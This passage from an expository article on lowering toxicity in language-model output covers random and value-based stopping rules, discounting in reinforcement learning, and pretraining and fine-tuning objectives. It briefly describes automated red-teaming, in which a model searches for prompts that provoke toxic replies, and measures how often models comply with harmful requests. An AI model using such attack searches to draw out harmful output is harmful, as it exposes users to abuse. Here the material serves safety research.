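$$P=\sum_{k\ge1}\Pr(N\ge k)\,(1-h)^{k-1}\,h=h\,\mathbb{E}[M]$$

Dividing by $\mathbb{E}[M]$ gives $h$ for any distribution of $N$. The coin reduces the average number of such tokens the program writes per text from 181 to 80, and the share of texts that turn toxic from 18.1% to 8.0%. A developer who needs 100,000 tokens of text, and abandons each text once it turns toxic, should expect about 100 toxic texts with or without the coin.

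If the hazard were constant, even a perfect classifier could not improve on this ratio, because every unfinished text would be equally risky. Content-dependent stopping can work only because real hazards differ between texts.

### When the hazard changes along the text

Cutting texts short can even be counterproductive if most of the risk is at the beginning. Suppose the hazard is 0.002 per token for the first 50 tokens and 0.0005 after that. A 200-token text then has a 16.1% risk of being toxic, and cutting it to 50 tokens lowers the risk to 9.5%. But a reader who wants 200 tokens then needs four short texts, and the chance that at least one of them is toxic is $1-(1-0.095)^4$, or 33%.

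The next table compares four stopping rules. The last column gives the number of texts that turn toxic per 1,000 tokens, again leaving out tokens written after the turn. With the constant hazard of 0.001, that number is always 1.0.

| Rule | Mean permitted length | Risk per text, constant hazard | Risk per text, falling hazard | Toxic texts per 1,000 tokens, falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
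| 200 tokens | 200 | 18.1% | 16.1% | 0.9 |
| Coin with s = 0.01, at most 200 tokens | 86 | 8.0% | 9.5% | 1.2 |
| 86 tokens | 86 | 8.2% | 11.1% | 1.4 |
| 50 tokens | 50 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 2.0 |

When the hazard falls as a text gets longer, random stopping produces clearly less toxicity per token than a fixed limit with the same mean length, because some texts reach the later, safer tokens. It still produces more toxicity per token than letting every text run to 200 tokens.

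Another way to compare the rules is by how long the first toxic text takes to appear. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that the number of independently drawn texts up to and including the first unsafe one follows a geometric distribution, whose mean is one divided by the risk per text. At a risk of 9.5% and 50 tokens per text, the first toxic text is on average the 10th or 11th, which takes about 525 tokens. At 16.1% and 200 tokens per text, it is on average the 6th, which takes about 1,200 tokens.

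If the hazard rises instead, several short texts carry less risk than one long text of the same total length. With a hazard of 0.0005 per token for the first 150 tokens and 0.002 for the last 50, a full text has a 16.1% risk, while four texts of 50 tokens have a combined risk of 9.5%. Starting afresh therefore reduces the risk when conversations deteriorate, but increases it when the danger comes from the prompt.

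Measuring which of these cases applies is harder than it sounds, because a pooled hazard can fall even if no individual hazard does. Suppose that 10% of prompts have a constant hazard of 0.01 and the rest have none. The average hazard starts at 0.001. After 50 tokens many of the risky texts have already turned toxic, so the hazard among the clean ones is only 0.00063, and after 200 tokens it is 0.00015. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives the general pattern for hazards that follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative. The share of texts surviving to time $t$ is then

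$$S(t)=\frac{1}{(1+t/\beta)^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the shape and scale of the distribution. The pooled hazard is $\alpha/(\beta+t)$, which falls steadily.

This kind of fall affects four short texts differently. In the two-group example, one 200-token text has a risk of 8.7%. Four 50-token continuations of the same prompt have the same combined risk, because that prompt's hazard never changed. Four continuations of different prompts have a combined risk of 14.9%, because each new prompt is another chance to draw a risky one. A study would have to follow individual prompts to tell the cases apart.

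Within a single text, the hazard is probably uneven too. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) used survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times, to study when one different token would sharply change the final outcome. It found that the chance of such a change spiked at particular tokens, and that small chances also accumulated over a sequence. Although these changes in outcome are different from toxicity, the risk of an obscenity after "she's full of" would follow the same pattern, staying near zero for several words and then jumping to 20%. A stopping rule with the same chance of ending the text at every token is as likely to stop just after such a spike as just before it.

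### Stopping when the expected value is low

A stopping rule that takes the text into account can target the points where toxicity is likely. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) analyses such rules mainly for mathematical reasoning, but its theorems cover any bounded reward. At each token, the program can abandon the text and use a fallback instead, such as a refusal or a referral to a human. A finished text earns a reward, which for toxicity would be 1 if it is clean and 0 if it is toxic. The fallback earns a fixed reward $r_\perp$ between 0 and 1, which the developer chooses. The value $V$ of an unfinished text is its expected final reward, here the probability that it will end up clean.

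This program discards the truncated text, whereas the program in the hazard model shows it to the reader. If the program discards every 200-token text that the coin interrupts, 13.4% of the texts survive, and 18.1% of those are toxic, the same share as before. Davidov and colleagues make the same point about abstaining at random, where the share of bad outputs among the discarded texts equals the base rate.

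Let $p$ be the probability of stopping at some point in a text and $C$ the expected reward from continuing. The value at that point is

$$V=p\,r_\perp+(1-p)\,C$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so its highest point is at one of the ends. If $C$ is less than $r_\perp$, the best choice is to stop for certain, and if $C$ is greater, the best choice is never to stop there. An intermediate probability is as good only if the two are exactly equal. Suppose, for instance, that the fallback is worth 0.8 and that the program meets two kinds of unfinished text equally often, one with a 0.9 chance of ending clean and the other with a 0.5 chance:

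| Rule at this point | Safer text | Riskier text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Stop with probability 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Stop with probability 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Always stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Stop only the riskier text | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The coin discards some of the safer texts and lets most of the riskier ones through.

Using this directly as a rule is circular, because $C$ depends on when the program will stop later. Davidov and colleagues avoid the circularity by using $V$, the value the text would have if the program never stopped. Under their rule, dynamic value-thresholding, the program abandons the text as soon as $V$ falls below $r_\perp$. They prove that from any unfinished text, the expected reward under the rule is at least as high as both $r_\perp$ and $V$. The proof works backwards from the last token. At each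 point, the program either stops and receives $r_\perp$, if that is larger than $V$, or continues to texts for which the claim already holds. The rule is strictly better than never stopping whenever the model can reach some unfinished text with a value below $r_\perp$.

They also compare it with making the same test only once, at a fixed position $k$. Judging the prompt alone is the case $k=1$, and the dynamic rule always does at least as well as that. For later positions, the guarantee contains a correction:

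$$J_{\text{dynamic}}\ \ge\ J_{\text{fixed}}-\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf 1\{\tau<k\}\,(V_{k-1}-r_\perp)^+\right]$$

$J$ is the expected reward of each rule, $\tau$ is the position at which the dynamic rule stops, and $V_{k-1}$ is the value just before token $k$. The superscript plus means that negative amounts count as zero. The correction is the reward lost by stopping texts that would have recovered.

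An invented example shows how the loss arises. Let $r_\perp$ be 0.5 and let a text start with a value of 0.4. After one more token, the value will be 0.8 or 0 with equal probability. The dynamic rule stops immediately because 0.4 is below 0.5, and it gets a reward of 0.5. A rule that waits for that token before deciding would continue if the value is 0.8 and stop if it is 0. Its expected reward is (0.8 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.65, so the dynamic rule loses 0.15 by stopping too early.

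Davidov and colleagues show that the correction disappears if a low-value text can never recover by position $k$. Under the hazard model's assumption, a text that is already toxic cannot recover, but one that is only at risk of becoming toxic may. For example, the chance of a clean ending drops after "she's full of" but recovers if the next word is "water". The dynamic rule could therefore abandon harmless sentences that a slightly later check would have kept.

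The strongest theorem is that the dynamic rule is the best of all possible stopping rules, but it holds only if the underlying model is optimal and there is no KL penalty. For toxicity, these conditions come close to assuming that the problem is already solved. An optimal model would write a clean text whenever one exists, so its value would always be 1 except after prompts that allow no clean continuation, and the rule would have no role once the text was under way.

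There is also a limit on how much stopping can help. The gain over never stopping is at most $\alpha_1 r_\perp+(\alpha-\alpha_1)L$, where $\alpha$ is the share of texts abandoned, $\alpha_1$ is the share abandoned before the first token, and $L$ is the largest change in value that one token can cause. $L$ may be small for a long proof, because a single token rarely decides the outcome. For toxicity, one slur can take the value from nearly 1 to 0, so $L$ is close to 1 and the limit is too loose to be useful.

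All of these guarantees assume that the program uses the exact value of $V$. In practice, Davidov and colleagues estimate it with a probe, a small neural network that takes the language model's internal activations at each token as input. They prove that training the probe on finished texts recovers the true value if the probe is flexible enough to represent it. Real probes make errors, but in the researchers' experiments, including one on toxicity, the estimates were good enough to beat rules that used only the prompt.

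### What might still favour chance

Random stopping needs no labelled texts, classifier or access to the model's internals. It saves little computation, since the probe of Davidov and colleagues adds only about 10,000 parameters to models with billions. Working without access to the internals matters more, because a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't read its activations. But a fixed length limit takes just as little computation and is easier to explain to users.

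A more distinctive advantage of the coin is that users can't predict where a text will end. A user who knows that every text ends at token 86 can ask for the insult in the first sentence, and a user who knows which classifier filters the output can look for wording that it misses. The coin gives users no fixed endpoint or classifier to work around, but it gives little protection against those who try repeatedly. The fixed limit always cuts off an insult at token 90, while a coin with $s=0.01$ lets 40% of texts get that far, so a user who tries five times has a 93% chance of seeing the insult at least once.

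Randomness can also help when texts are tied. The straight-line argument assigns a value, $r_\perp$, to stopping. If the developer instead has a quota, such as discarding at most 10% of texts, a group of texts with equal estimated values may be too large to discard entirely. The developer can then use up the quota by discarding a random part of the group. This is a reason to randomise at the threshold, after a classifier has scored the texts, but not to decide at random whether to stop at every token.

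Despite these advantages, random stopping damages ordinary text. In *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-32B to generate 200 replies to each of 300 prompts. If the chance of stopping were constant, the standard deviation of reply length would be about equal to the mean. They measured a ratio of standard deviation to mean of about 0.15, because a model's chance of ending is very low at first and rises over hundreds of tokens as the reply nears completion.

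Random stopping ignores the content of a reply, so it interrupts replies that the model would have finished. Qwen3-32B's replies had a mean length of 908 tokens. If the probability of stopping at each token is $s=0.001$, a reply of that length has a 40% chance of being completed. At $s=0.01$, the chance is about one in 9,000. A stopping probability high enough to give meaningful protection in a 200-token text would therefore leave a typical chatbot with almost no complete answers.

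### Random stopping during training

Developers could also use random stopping while they train a model with rewards (reinforcement learning), where it is equivalent to discounting, which developers often use already. Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives after $n$ steps by $\gamma^n$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, interprets this as a chance of $1-\gamma$ that the interaction will end at the next step.

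The equivalence takes one line to derive. If the program ends the text with probability $s$ before each token, it reaches token $n$ with probability $(1-s)^n$, so the expected total of the rewards $r_n$ is

$$\sum_{n\ge1}(1-s)^n\,r_n=\sum_{n\ge1}\gamma^n\,r_n\qquad\text{with }\gamma=1-s$$

Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, prove this as a lemma and trace the observation back to 1970. The toxicity formula from the hazard model is the special case in which the only reward is a penalty of 1 when the text turns toxic. The expected discounted penalty is then $\gamma h/(1-\gamma(1-h))$.

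The result assumes that the chance of stopping does not depend on the text. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that a constant discount factor may be inaccurate when the chance of stopping depends on the state or the action. For such cases, *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) uses a discount factor that changes with the costs accumulated so far. A rule that stops risky texts would correspond to a varying discount factor of this kind, so rewards after a risky passage would count for less.

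Because of this equivalence, training with random stopping puts little pressure on the model to stay polite late in a text. With $s=0.01$, an insult at token 10 carries 90% of its full penalty on average, an insult at token 100 carries 37%, and one at token 300 carries 5%. If the developer then releases the model without random stopping, readers will see the later text, which received the least training.

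Rewarding clean endings instead of penalising insults distorts training in a different way. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that discounting a reward given at the end changes nothing if all episodes have the same length, since it shrinks every reward by the same factor. If episodes can end early, discounting favours the ones that finish sooner. Suppose a 20-token reply is clean 80% of the time and a 100-token reply 99% of the time. At $\gamma=0.99$ the short reply is worth 0.65 and the long one 0.36, so training would favour the reply that is more often toxic.

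The paper also gives a condition, $\gamma\ge(1-\xi)^{1/H}$, for keeping this bias below a chosen level $\xi$ over at most $H$ steps. For a bias of at most 5% over 200 tokens, $\gamma$ must be at least 0.99974. A coin with this $\gamma$ would interrupt only 5% of 200-token texts, too few to reduce toxicity noticeably.

Ribera Borrell and colleagues stress that random stopping is equivalent to discounting only in expectation. Under discounting, the penalty for an insult at token 100 is always 0.37, whereas under random stopping it is 1 in 37% of cases and 0 in the rest. This makes the training signal noisier, so developers would need more samples to average out the noise.

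Random lengths also affect the policy gradient, the direction in which training should move the parameters to increase the expected reward. For a language model, the policy $\pi$ is the set of next-token probabilities. If $N$ is the random stopping time, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}[N+1]\;\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(s,a)\,Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

The second expectation is an average over the situations $s$ that occur and the actions $a$ taken in them, and $Q$ is the expected reward that follows. Common versions of the formula leave out the factor $\mathbb{E}[N+1]$ on the grounds that it only rescales the learning rate, the size of each training step. Ribera Borrell and colleagues object that the factor changes as the policy changes. In one of their tests, a simulated car learned to reach a hilltop in about 100 steps instead of 10,000, so leaving out the factor made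 the training steps increasingly large relative to those of the complete formula. In a molecular simulation, training with the complete formula converged about twice as fast.

A coin with constant $s$ doesn't cause this problem by itself, because the mean length it permits is the same for every model. The problem appears if the model can also end its own texts. If training shortens them from 200 tokens to 50, leaving out the factor makes the effective learning rate about four times larger. Summing the gradient over each whole text, instead of averaging over tokens, gives the correct result without the factor. Ribera Borrell and colleagues show that this form stays the same when the stopping time is random.

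### Models with a built-in ending

A stopping chance can also be part of the model itself. Ordinary language models have no guarantee of ever stopping, because top-k and nucleus sampling discard improbable tokens, and the end-of-text token may be among the discarded ones at every step. In 2020, Welleck and colleagues proposed a self-terminating model to prevent this. Choi, Cho and Lee (2022), in *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, give its end probability at step $t$ as

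$$\alpha_t=1-\prod_{i=1}^{t}(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma_i$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant and $\sigma_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the text so far. Every further factor is below 1, so the product shrinks towards zero and $\alpha_t$ rises towards 1. At some point the end-of-text token becomes so probable that no sampling method discards it.

The steady rise is a poor description of language. Choi and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned both "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl". The end probability should be high after "boy" and then drop sharply if a comma follows, but in the original design it can never drop. Their alternative is

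$$\alpha_t=(1-\sigma_t)\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\bigr)+\sigma_t$$

The new version lets the end probability move freely between 1 and a rising lower bound, $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$. This bound tends to 1, so texts still have to end. The new version predicted real text better than the original (lower perplexity) and prevented endless output in tests that included a fine-tuned GPT-2.

The lower bound on the stopping probability rises with every token. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, it is 0.1% at the first token, 9.5% at the hundredth and 63% at the thousandth. If tokens are sampled from the unadjusted probabilities, at most 28% of texts would get past 50 tokens and fewer than 1% past 100. With a constant stopping probability of $s=0.001$, 90% would get past 100. A developer who wants long texts therefore needs a far smaller $\varepsilon$.

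Choi and colleagues designed this method to prevent endless text and did not test it on toxicity. In the hazard model, it could reduce toxicity only by limiting length, as any other limit would. It has a practical advantage over an external coin because the network learns where human texts end and can place most of its endings there, so fewer texts break off mid-sentence. However, the likelihood objective does not reward ending a text to avoid a likely insult.

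## Experiments that change the objective during pretraining

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a network with random initial parameters learns to predict web text. Researchers can pretrain several models with the same architecture on the same text but with different objectives. If one model then writes fewer insults, its objective is the likely cause. Comparing finished products from different companies could not establish this, because they differ in too many ways.

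Training a separate model for each objective is expensive, so these experiments use models with 124 million to 1.7 billion parameters, while commercial models can have hundreds of billions. The experiments can show that an objective reduces toxicity in a small model, but not how much it would reduce toxicity in a current commercial model.

### Five alternatives to plain likelihood

In 2023, Korbak and colleagues trained language models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 on 3.3 billion tokens from a public text collection. They used the classifier Detoxify to score each sentence in the training text for toxicity. One model used the plain likelihood objective, and the others used filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression. Each model then generated 4,096 texts of 10 to 128 tokens without a prompt, which the researchers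 also scored with Detoxify.

The plain model's texts had an average toxicity score of 0.0141. Conditional training lowered the average to 0.0011. Filtering gave the second-largest reduction, unlikelihood also gave a large one, and the two regression methods gave only a small one. With conditional training and filtering, toxicity was still falling when the training text ran out.

To measure any loss of general ability, the researchers trained each model further on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They also trained a second set of models to avoid revealing personal information. The table shows the average GLUE scores (higher is better) and the batch size, which is the number of text passages the model processes before each parameter update.

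| Objective | GLUE, toxicity models | Batch size | GLUE, privacy models | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain likelihood | 72.1 | 64 | 72.1 | 64 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 64 | 72.5 | 64 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 64 | 71.4 | 64 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 64 | 72.9 | 64 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 1,024 | 72.7 | 64 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 1,024 | 70.1 | 64 |

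A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so the model with reward-weighted regression had learned little useful for these tasks. The main reason may be the batch size rather than the objective. Korbak and colleagues tuned the batch size separately for each objective, and a model trained on 1,024 passages per update gets one sixteenth as many updates from the same text as a model trained on 64. In the privacy experiment, where every model had a batch size of 64, both regression methods did much better. Their other settings also differed between the experiments, so the batch size is only a probable explanation, but the low scores are weak evidence against the regression methods themselves.

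Reward-weighted regression probably reduced toxicity only slightly because the researchers set $\beta$ to 1, so a sentence that was certainly toxic still counted 37% as much during training as a clean one.

Korbak and colleagues also used InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model that follows written instructions, to simulate an attacker searching for prompts that provoke toxic replies. The search began with difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. In each of ten rounds, a program picked four prompts, favouring those that had provoked the most toxic replies, and InstructGPT wrote 20 similar ones. The worst prompt found for each model produced replies with an average toxicity score of 0.96 for the plain model, 0.16 for conditional training and 0.008 for unlikelihood. Average toxicity was still rising after ten rounds for all the alternative objectives, so a longer attack would have done better.

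### Why conditional training came out best

Unlikelihood training made the model more resistant to the attacker than conditional training did, but it also damaged the model more. The unlikelihood model had very low accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, while the conditionally trained model scored slightly higher than the plain model. The threshold for the unlikelihood penalty was a toxicity score of about 0.0008, far below the usual 0.5, so the penalty applied to every token of many harmless sentences.

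Conditional training can be just as strict without this damage because it never lowers the probability of real text. In an online discussion of the paper, the researchers said they put the "good" marker on only about the safest 5% of sentences. For filtering, they kept the best-scoring 25% of the text and trained on it four times. The conditional model trained on all 3.3 billion tokens but imitated only the safest 5% when generating text. A filter that kept only 5% would have left about 170 million tokens, and the model would have had to train on them twenty times.

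The rest of the prompt can weaken the marker's effect. In the attack experiment, the hostile prompt came directly after the "good" marker, a combination that almost never appeared in the training text. Unlikelihood lowers the probability of toxic words regardless of which marker comes first, which probably explains why it did better in that experiment.

### Starting early or correcting later

Korbak and colleagues then tested whether the new objective must be used from the start of training. They took the plain model after 50% or 90% of its training and continued with each alternative objective for the remaining 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens, respectively. None of these models became as clean as the one that used conditional training throughout. For personal information, that model scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 after 1.6 billion tokens of correction and 0.0023 after 330 million.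 It also resisted the simulated attacker better than the models corrected for 330 million tokens, and usually better than those corrected for 1.6 billion.

The comparison is a little unfair to late correction, because a model that has never seen the "good" and "bad" markers must first learn what they mean. The researchers saw toxicity and general ability worsen for about the first 100 million tokens, almost a third of the shorter run. But both runs were long by ordinary standards, since developers often use less than 2% of the training budget for fine-tuning. The researchers left out reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the usual method at the time, because they could not get competitive results from it.

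### Tracing toxic output to training tokens

A classifier can find rude sentences in the training text, but those are not necessarily the ones that make a model write rude text. Coalson and colleagues tried to find the responsible tokens directly with influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more. For an example $x$ and a toxic completion $c$ of a prompt $p$, the influence is

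$$\mathcal I=-\nabla_\theta\log P(c\mid p)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x)$$

Training on $x$ moves the parameters against the gradient of its loss, $\nabla_\theta L(x)$. The matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives of the loss on the whole training text, and its inverse shrinks the movement in directions that would raise that loss steeply. The first factor measures how the movement changes the log-probability of the toxic completion. Suppose a model has two parameters, and extra weight on $x$ would move them by +0.3 and −0.1. If the log-probability of an insult rises by 2 per unit of the first parameter and 1 per unit of the second, the influence is 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. The positive sign means that extra weight on $x$ makes the insult more likely.

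The researchers first tried removing the most influential training passages and retraining the model. With a model of 160 million parameters, removing up to 10% of the text lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered toxicity by a third but raised perplexity by 21%. One reason for the limited success is that a single score for a long passage mixes a few toxic words with hundreds of harmless ones. Another is that some toxic text always remains, and the model still learns from it.

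Their method, IF-Guide, therefore scores individual tokens and penalises them instead of deleting them:

1. An ordinarily trained model supplies the gradients for toxic completions from RealToxicityPrompts, and the program subtracts the gradients for non-toxic ones.
2. The program computes the influence of every token in the training text and treats the top 1% as suspect.
3. It ranks documents by how many suspect tokens they contain and how high those tokens score, because isolated high scores are often errors.
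4. Working down the ranking, it selects each suspect token and its immediate neighbours until it has 2% of the text, or 20 million of a billion tokens.
5. A new model trains from scratch with reversed likelihood on the selected tokens and ordinary likelihood on the rest.

Penalizing the selected tokens reduced toxicity more than skipping them in the loss. For a model with 410 million parameters, expected maximum toxicity was 0.14 with the penalty and 0.30 with skipping alone. Perplexity rose only from 20.8 to 21.9. At penalty strengths above 1, training broke down and the models repeated tokens endlessly, as one would expect from a loss without a lower bound. Using two neighbours on each side instead of one raised toxicity to 0.48, close to that of an untreated model.

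The next table gives the main results for a model with one billion parameters. Reward-augmented decoding does not change the model's parameters and uses a second model to adjust the next-token probabilities during generation.

| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.591 | 18.7 | 0.509 |
| Removing texts with banned words | 0.458 | 0.448 | 18.5 | 0.498 |
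| Removing texts the classifier flags | 0.375 | 0.357 | 18.6 | 0.491 |
| DPO after training | 0.437 | 0.433 | 19.1 | 0.544 |
| Reward-augmented decoding | 0.162 | 0.138 | not reported | 0.522 |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 0.065 | 22.2 | 0.464 |

IF-Guide had the lowest toxicity but the worst perplexity and accuracy. The increase in perplexity also grew with model size, from about 4% in the model with 160 million parameters to 19% in this one. It was 29% in a Llama model of about the same size. Coalson and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of training text and expect the method to scale well, but their results cannot confirm this.

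The improvement is also smaller when a different classifier measures it. The experiment used Detoxify both to select the toxic completions that guided the method and to score the results, so some of the gain may come from avoiding the particular text that Detoxify flags. With a classifier for implicit insults and stereotypes, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.548 to 0.245, a factor of 2.2 instead of 5. That is still a large reduction and the best result among the methods in the table.

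Scoring a billion tokens with the Llama model would take 145 hours on one Nvidia H100, a processor built for AI. A faster procedure and a model with 160 million parameters cut this to 7.5 hours, and the tokens that small model chose worked almost as well for the larger models. At the same rate, ten trillion tokens would take about 75,000 processor-hours. No one knows whether such a small model could pick the right tokens for one with hundreds of billions of parameters, and the researchers say the method is not yet practical at that scale.

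IF-Guide also weakens the case that correction has to begin early. The researchers applied the same penalty to models already trained on plain likelihood, for up to 800 million more tokens. Expected maximum toxicity fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, compared with 4.2 to 5.5 when the penalty was used from the start, and perplexity rose by at most 0.5%. Korbak and colleagues found a clear advantage to starting early, but their method depends on new markers. A direct penalty on toxic tokens seems to lose less by starting late, and it does much less damage to fluency.

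### Tags and filters in a larger model

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried the marker idea on models of 1.7 billion parameters, almost 14 times the size of those in the 2023 study. A classifier rated web pages for safety, and the researchers inserted a warning tag at random positions in the unsafe ones. During generation, a search procedure keeps several candidate texts and checks how likely the tag is to come next in each. It discards the half where the tag is most likely, then chooses among the rest.

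The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The results are only indirect evidence about toxicity, because a model can politely explain how to commit fraud or rudely refuse a request.

The researchers changed the training text in stages. After pretraining, each model learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then had further training on school mathematics, which often weakens refusals. The attack success rates after all of this were:

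| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text with the best safety rating | 43.8% |
| Unsafe text rewritten with explanations | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why the content is harmful | 20.0% |

The complete method, with tags and the search procedure, lowered the rate to about 8%. When the researchers introduced the tag only during instruction training, the rate was about 30%. Early tagging probably accounts for only part of this gap, because the late-tagged model had standard pretraining, apparently without the rewritten text, refusals and lessons. Those changes alone had lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%.

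The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is the most surprising result, since the model trained on the safest text was the easiest to misuse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model trained without unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it.

### The case for keeping toxic text

When the 2023 study appeared, someone on an internet forum made a similar objection, that a model that has not been exposed to toxic text may be unable to recognize it and so have trouble avoiding it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive language, so that it made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They trained each version twice from different random starts.

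They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including an instruction in the prompt to be respectful and steering, which shifts the network's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. The table compares the models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%. Toxicity is the Perspective score on RealToxicityPrompts, from 0 to 100. Loss is the average prediction loss on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

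| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan text | Loss | Toxicity, 10% 4chan text | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 2.60 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 31.0 | 2.62 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 2.63 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 20.4 | 2.72 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 2.88 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.0 | 2.68 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 2.71 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

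The 4chan text made the model much more toxic without correction, but after every type of correction, the model trained with it was less toxic than the model trained without it. Li and colleagues attribute this to a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which later methods can suppress more precisely. The benefit was greatest at around 10% 4chan text and shrank when they added much more.

The DPO result is the strongest evidence for their view, because toxicity was less than half as high at almost the same loss. The steering results are less convincing after accounting for loss. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean model gave 13.3 at 2.88. So on this benchmark, the 4chan model's advantage under strong steering came largely from accepting worse predictions. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups, the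 4chan model was still less toxic in the same comparison, at 8.2 against 19.8.

The experiment also lacks a control for the kind of text. Forum posts differ from web pages in more than rudeness, so a training mix with 10% polite forum conversation might also have helped the model respond to later training. In a separate test with 200 adversarial prompts, strongly steered models gave harmful answers to 46% of the prompts when trained without 4chan text and 38.5% when trained with it. With so few prompts, the gap could easily be due to chance.

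These results support only part of the forum objection. A model can write fewer insults without having seen many in training. Filtering lowered toxicity in the experiments of both Korbak and Coalson, and Li's uncorrected model was less toxic without the 4chan posts. Exposure to toxic text matters more when a developer later asks the model to avoid toxicity. On RealToxicityPrompts, the instruction to be respectful had almost no effect on the clean model but nearly halved the toxicity of the 4chan model. But on ToxiGen, the same instruction lowered the clean model's score from 41.4 to 32.1. Even the clean model had learned some toxicity, as its score of 31 shows.

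*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) gives another reason for caution about removing whole documents. It studied the removal of specialist knowledge such as medicine and dangerous biology. Models that had skipped only the relevant tokens later learned to refuse questions on the subject at least as well as unfiltered models, while models trained without whole documents generalised poorly. The paper's explanation is that a model can easily tell words it has trained on from words it has not. That distinction would help less with toxicity, because most words in an insult also occur in harmless sentences.

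A model can also train on toxic text without learning to write it. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) kept toxic tokens in the training text but did not reward the model for predicting them. The model still had to predict the harmless words that followed, which required some understanding of the toxic ones. They report that this improved recognition of toxic text without making the model's own output more toxic. In a similar experiment, Coalson and colleagues skipped their selected tokens without a penalty. Their model had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.30, compared with 0.36 for a model of the same size trained without the texts that Detoxify flagged.

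Developers still filter pretraining data. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexually explicit and other unsuitable material before pretraining and plan to add more specific filters for individual harms. They also trained a separate copy of the model on safety data and combined what it learned with the abilities of another copy. If Li and colleagues are right, the filtering could make that later safety training harder, but their evidence comes from much smaller models and from text with an unusually high share of abuse.

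## Experiments that change the objective after pretraining

Developers can also change the objective after pretraining by training a finished model a little further. This fine-tuning takes far less compute than a new pretraining run, so researchers can try an objective on an existing model such as GPT-2.

The simplest option keeps the likelihood objective and changes only the training text. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) includes this option in its comparison, using a GPT-2 Large trained further on non-toxic documents. On 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, that model's toxicity probability was 0.36, against 0.52 for the original model. An alternative objective is worth the added effort only if it brings the probability below 0.36.

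### Quark

Quark (short for Quantized Reward Konditioning) is a form of conditional training in which the model learns from its own output. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. The model continues a set of prompts, and a classifier scores each continuation. Lu and colleagues used 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and took the reward from Perspective, which also scored the final test.
2. A program adds the continuations to a pool, sorts the pool by reward and cuts it into five equal groups, or quantiles. Each quantile has its own marker.
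3. The model trains on texts from all five quantiles, each with its marker in front. A KL penalty keeps the model near the original.
4. The model writes new continuations with the best marker in front, and the cycle starts again.

After training, the program always supplies the best marker. The objective to maximise in step 3 is

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_k}\Bigl[\log p(y\mid x,r_k)-\beta\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid y_{<t},x,r_k)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

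where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a continuation, $D_k$ a quantile, $r_k$ its marker and $p_0$ the original model. Lu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05.

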